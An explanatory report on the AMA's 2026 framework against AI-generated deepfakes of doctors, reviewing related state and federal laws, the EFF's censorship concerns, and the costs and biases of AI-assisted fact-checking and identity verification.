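The American Medical Association (AMA) wants lawmakers to make platforms, hospitals and AI companies share this work. It announced a framework of seven principles on 29 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI deepfake policy framework*. The AMA's *AI-Generated Deepfakes* proposes making a doctor's name, face and voice protected interests and barring their use in AI-generated content without separate, specific consent that the doctor could withdraw. Content depicting a doctor would need a plain label and a watermark if AI had made or materially altered it. Platforms would have to provide rapid ways to report and remove health deepfakes, with set timelines, and keep records of how the content was made and spread.

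The framework also says that doctors should not have to monitor the internet for fakes of themselves. Doctors have a financial reason to want this, because patients harmed by following a fake doctor's advice might sue the real one, the AMA's chief executive told Axios.

A labelling rule mostly affects honest people. Someone faking Dr Hale to sell a supplement would ignore it, and viewers used to labels might take an unlabelled video as genuine. The proposed annual public report by a federal agency on impersonation incidents and removals would be more useful to assistants. It would improve on the scattered counts now available, but it would still not show how many genuine doctors' videos exist for comparison. None of the seven principles deals with confirming genuine videos, so the framework does little directly for a real doctor whom people mistake for a fake.

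### Laws against impersonating doctors

The framework has no legal force, and American law on the subject is piecemeal. State lawmakers introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in 2026, of which 29 had become law in 20 states when Manatt Health published *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Most of them don't concern impersonation.

California's AB 489 has barred AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a medical licence since 1 January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. Other laws protect anyone whose likeness is copied. Washington's ban on using a "forged digital likeness" without consent took effect on 11 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026). Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports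 that a law signed in July lets victims seek up to $25,000 for each fake photo or video. A New York law, due to take effect on 9 June, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, though Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) warned that the federal government might oppose it.

California's SB 1146, the bill aimed most directly at fake doctors, failed. It would have required advertisers of health products to disclose any AI-generated health professional, and would have let the impersonated person sue whoever made the advertisement. It exempted the likeness of a real professional who had agreed to its use and to everything it was made to say. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) supported the bill. But a committee held it back on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1146* (2026), and the session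 ended on 31 August, so its supporters would have to introduce a new one.

Even if it had passed, the bill would have left large gaps. It covered only advertising, as Loma Linda University (2026) points out, so it would have missed accounts that use fake doctors to gain followers without selling anything. It left platforms' legal immunity unchanged. A doctor would also have had to find the person who made the fake, which is difficult when sellers hide their identities or live abroad.

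The federal NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown has not licensed. The act, which the AMA supports, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who supports the act, proposed a bill that would let people sue over deepfakes, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

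Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the NO FAKES Act would add another layer of internet censorship. The liar's dividend strengthens this objection, because a doctor could demand that platforms remove a genuine recording of her bad advice by claiming it is fake, and a platform that feared a penalty might comply without checking. Any fast removal process therefore needs a quick way for people to appeal and get genuine recordings restored.

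### What these changes would cost

Curated evidence depends on the people who write it. PolitiFact produced about 25,000 fact checks in 18 years, while users of X sent Grok and Perplexity more than 1.5 million fact-check requests in about seven months of 2025. Software can match repeated questions to existing answers, but somebody has to investigate each new falsehood. If people ask assistants instead of reading or funding fact-checkers, the assistants will have less evidence to draw on. AI-written notes still need human raters, and fewer people have been rating notes since Grok's launch.

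Identity checks favour experts who work for large, well-documented institutions. Suppose an assistant can confirm 80% of genuine clips of doctors at a major hospital but only 20% of genuine clips of independent doctors. Suppose also that it never confirms a fake, and that one clip in ten is fake in both groups. Then 36% of the unconfirmed clips of hospital doctors are fake, but only 12% of the unconfirmed clips of independent doctors are. An assistant that treated all unconfirmed clips alike would be too suspicious of independent doctors and not suspicious enough of clips impersonating hospital doctors. Retired specialists and scientists at universities with poor websites would face the same problem as independent doctors.

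Somebody also has to decide which records count. A medical register lists who may treat patients, so it would include a licensed dermatologist who has never read about the supplement but not a biochemist who has studied it for twenty years. Choosing documents for a curated collection involves similar judgements. The sources that OpenAI's searching models cited in the PolitiFact test were nearly all credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but they leaned left politically. DeVerna and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the models, their search systems or the sources available. Whatever the cause, conservative users might distrust the assistant's answers.

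Community Notes spreads this power more widely, because a note appears only if people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. Yet Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes, so a few operators now influence which notes the raters can choose from. The raters' agreement also reflects what a broad public finds reasonable, and the few specialists who understand a new medical finding may be right when most raters are wrong.
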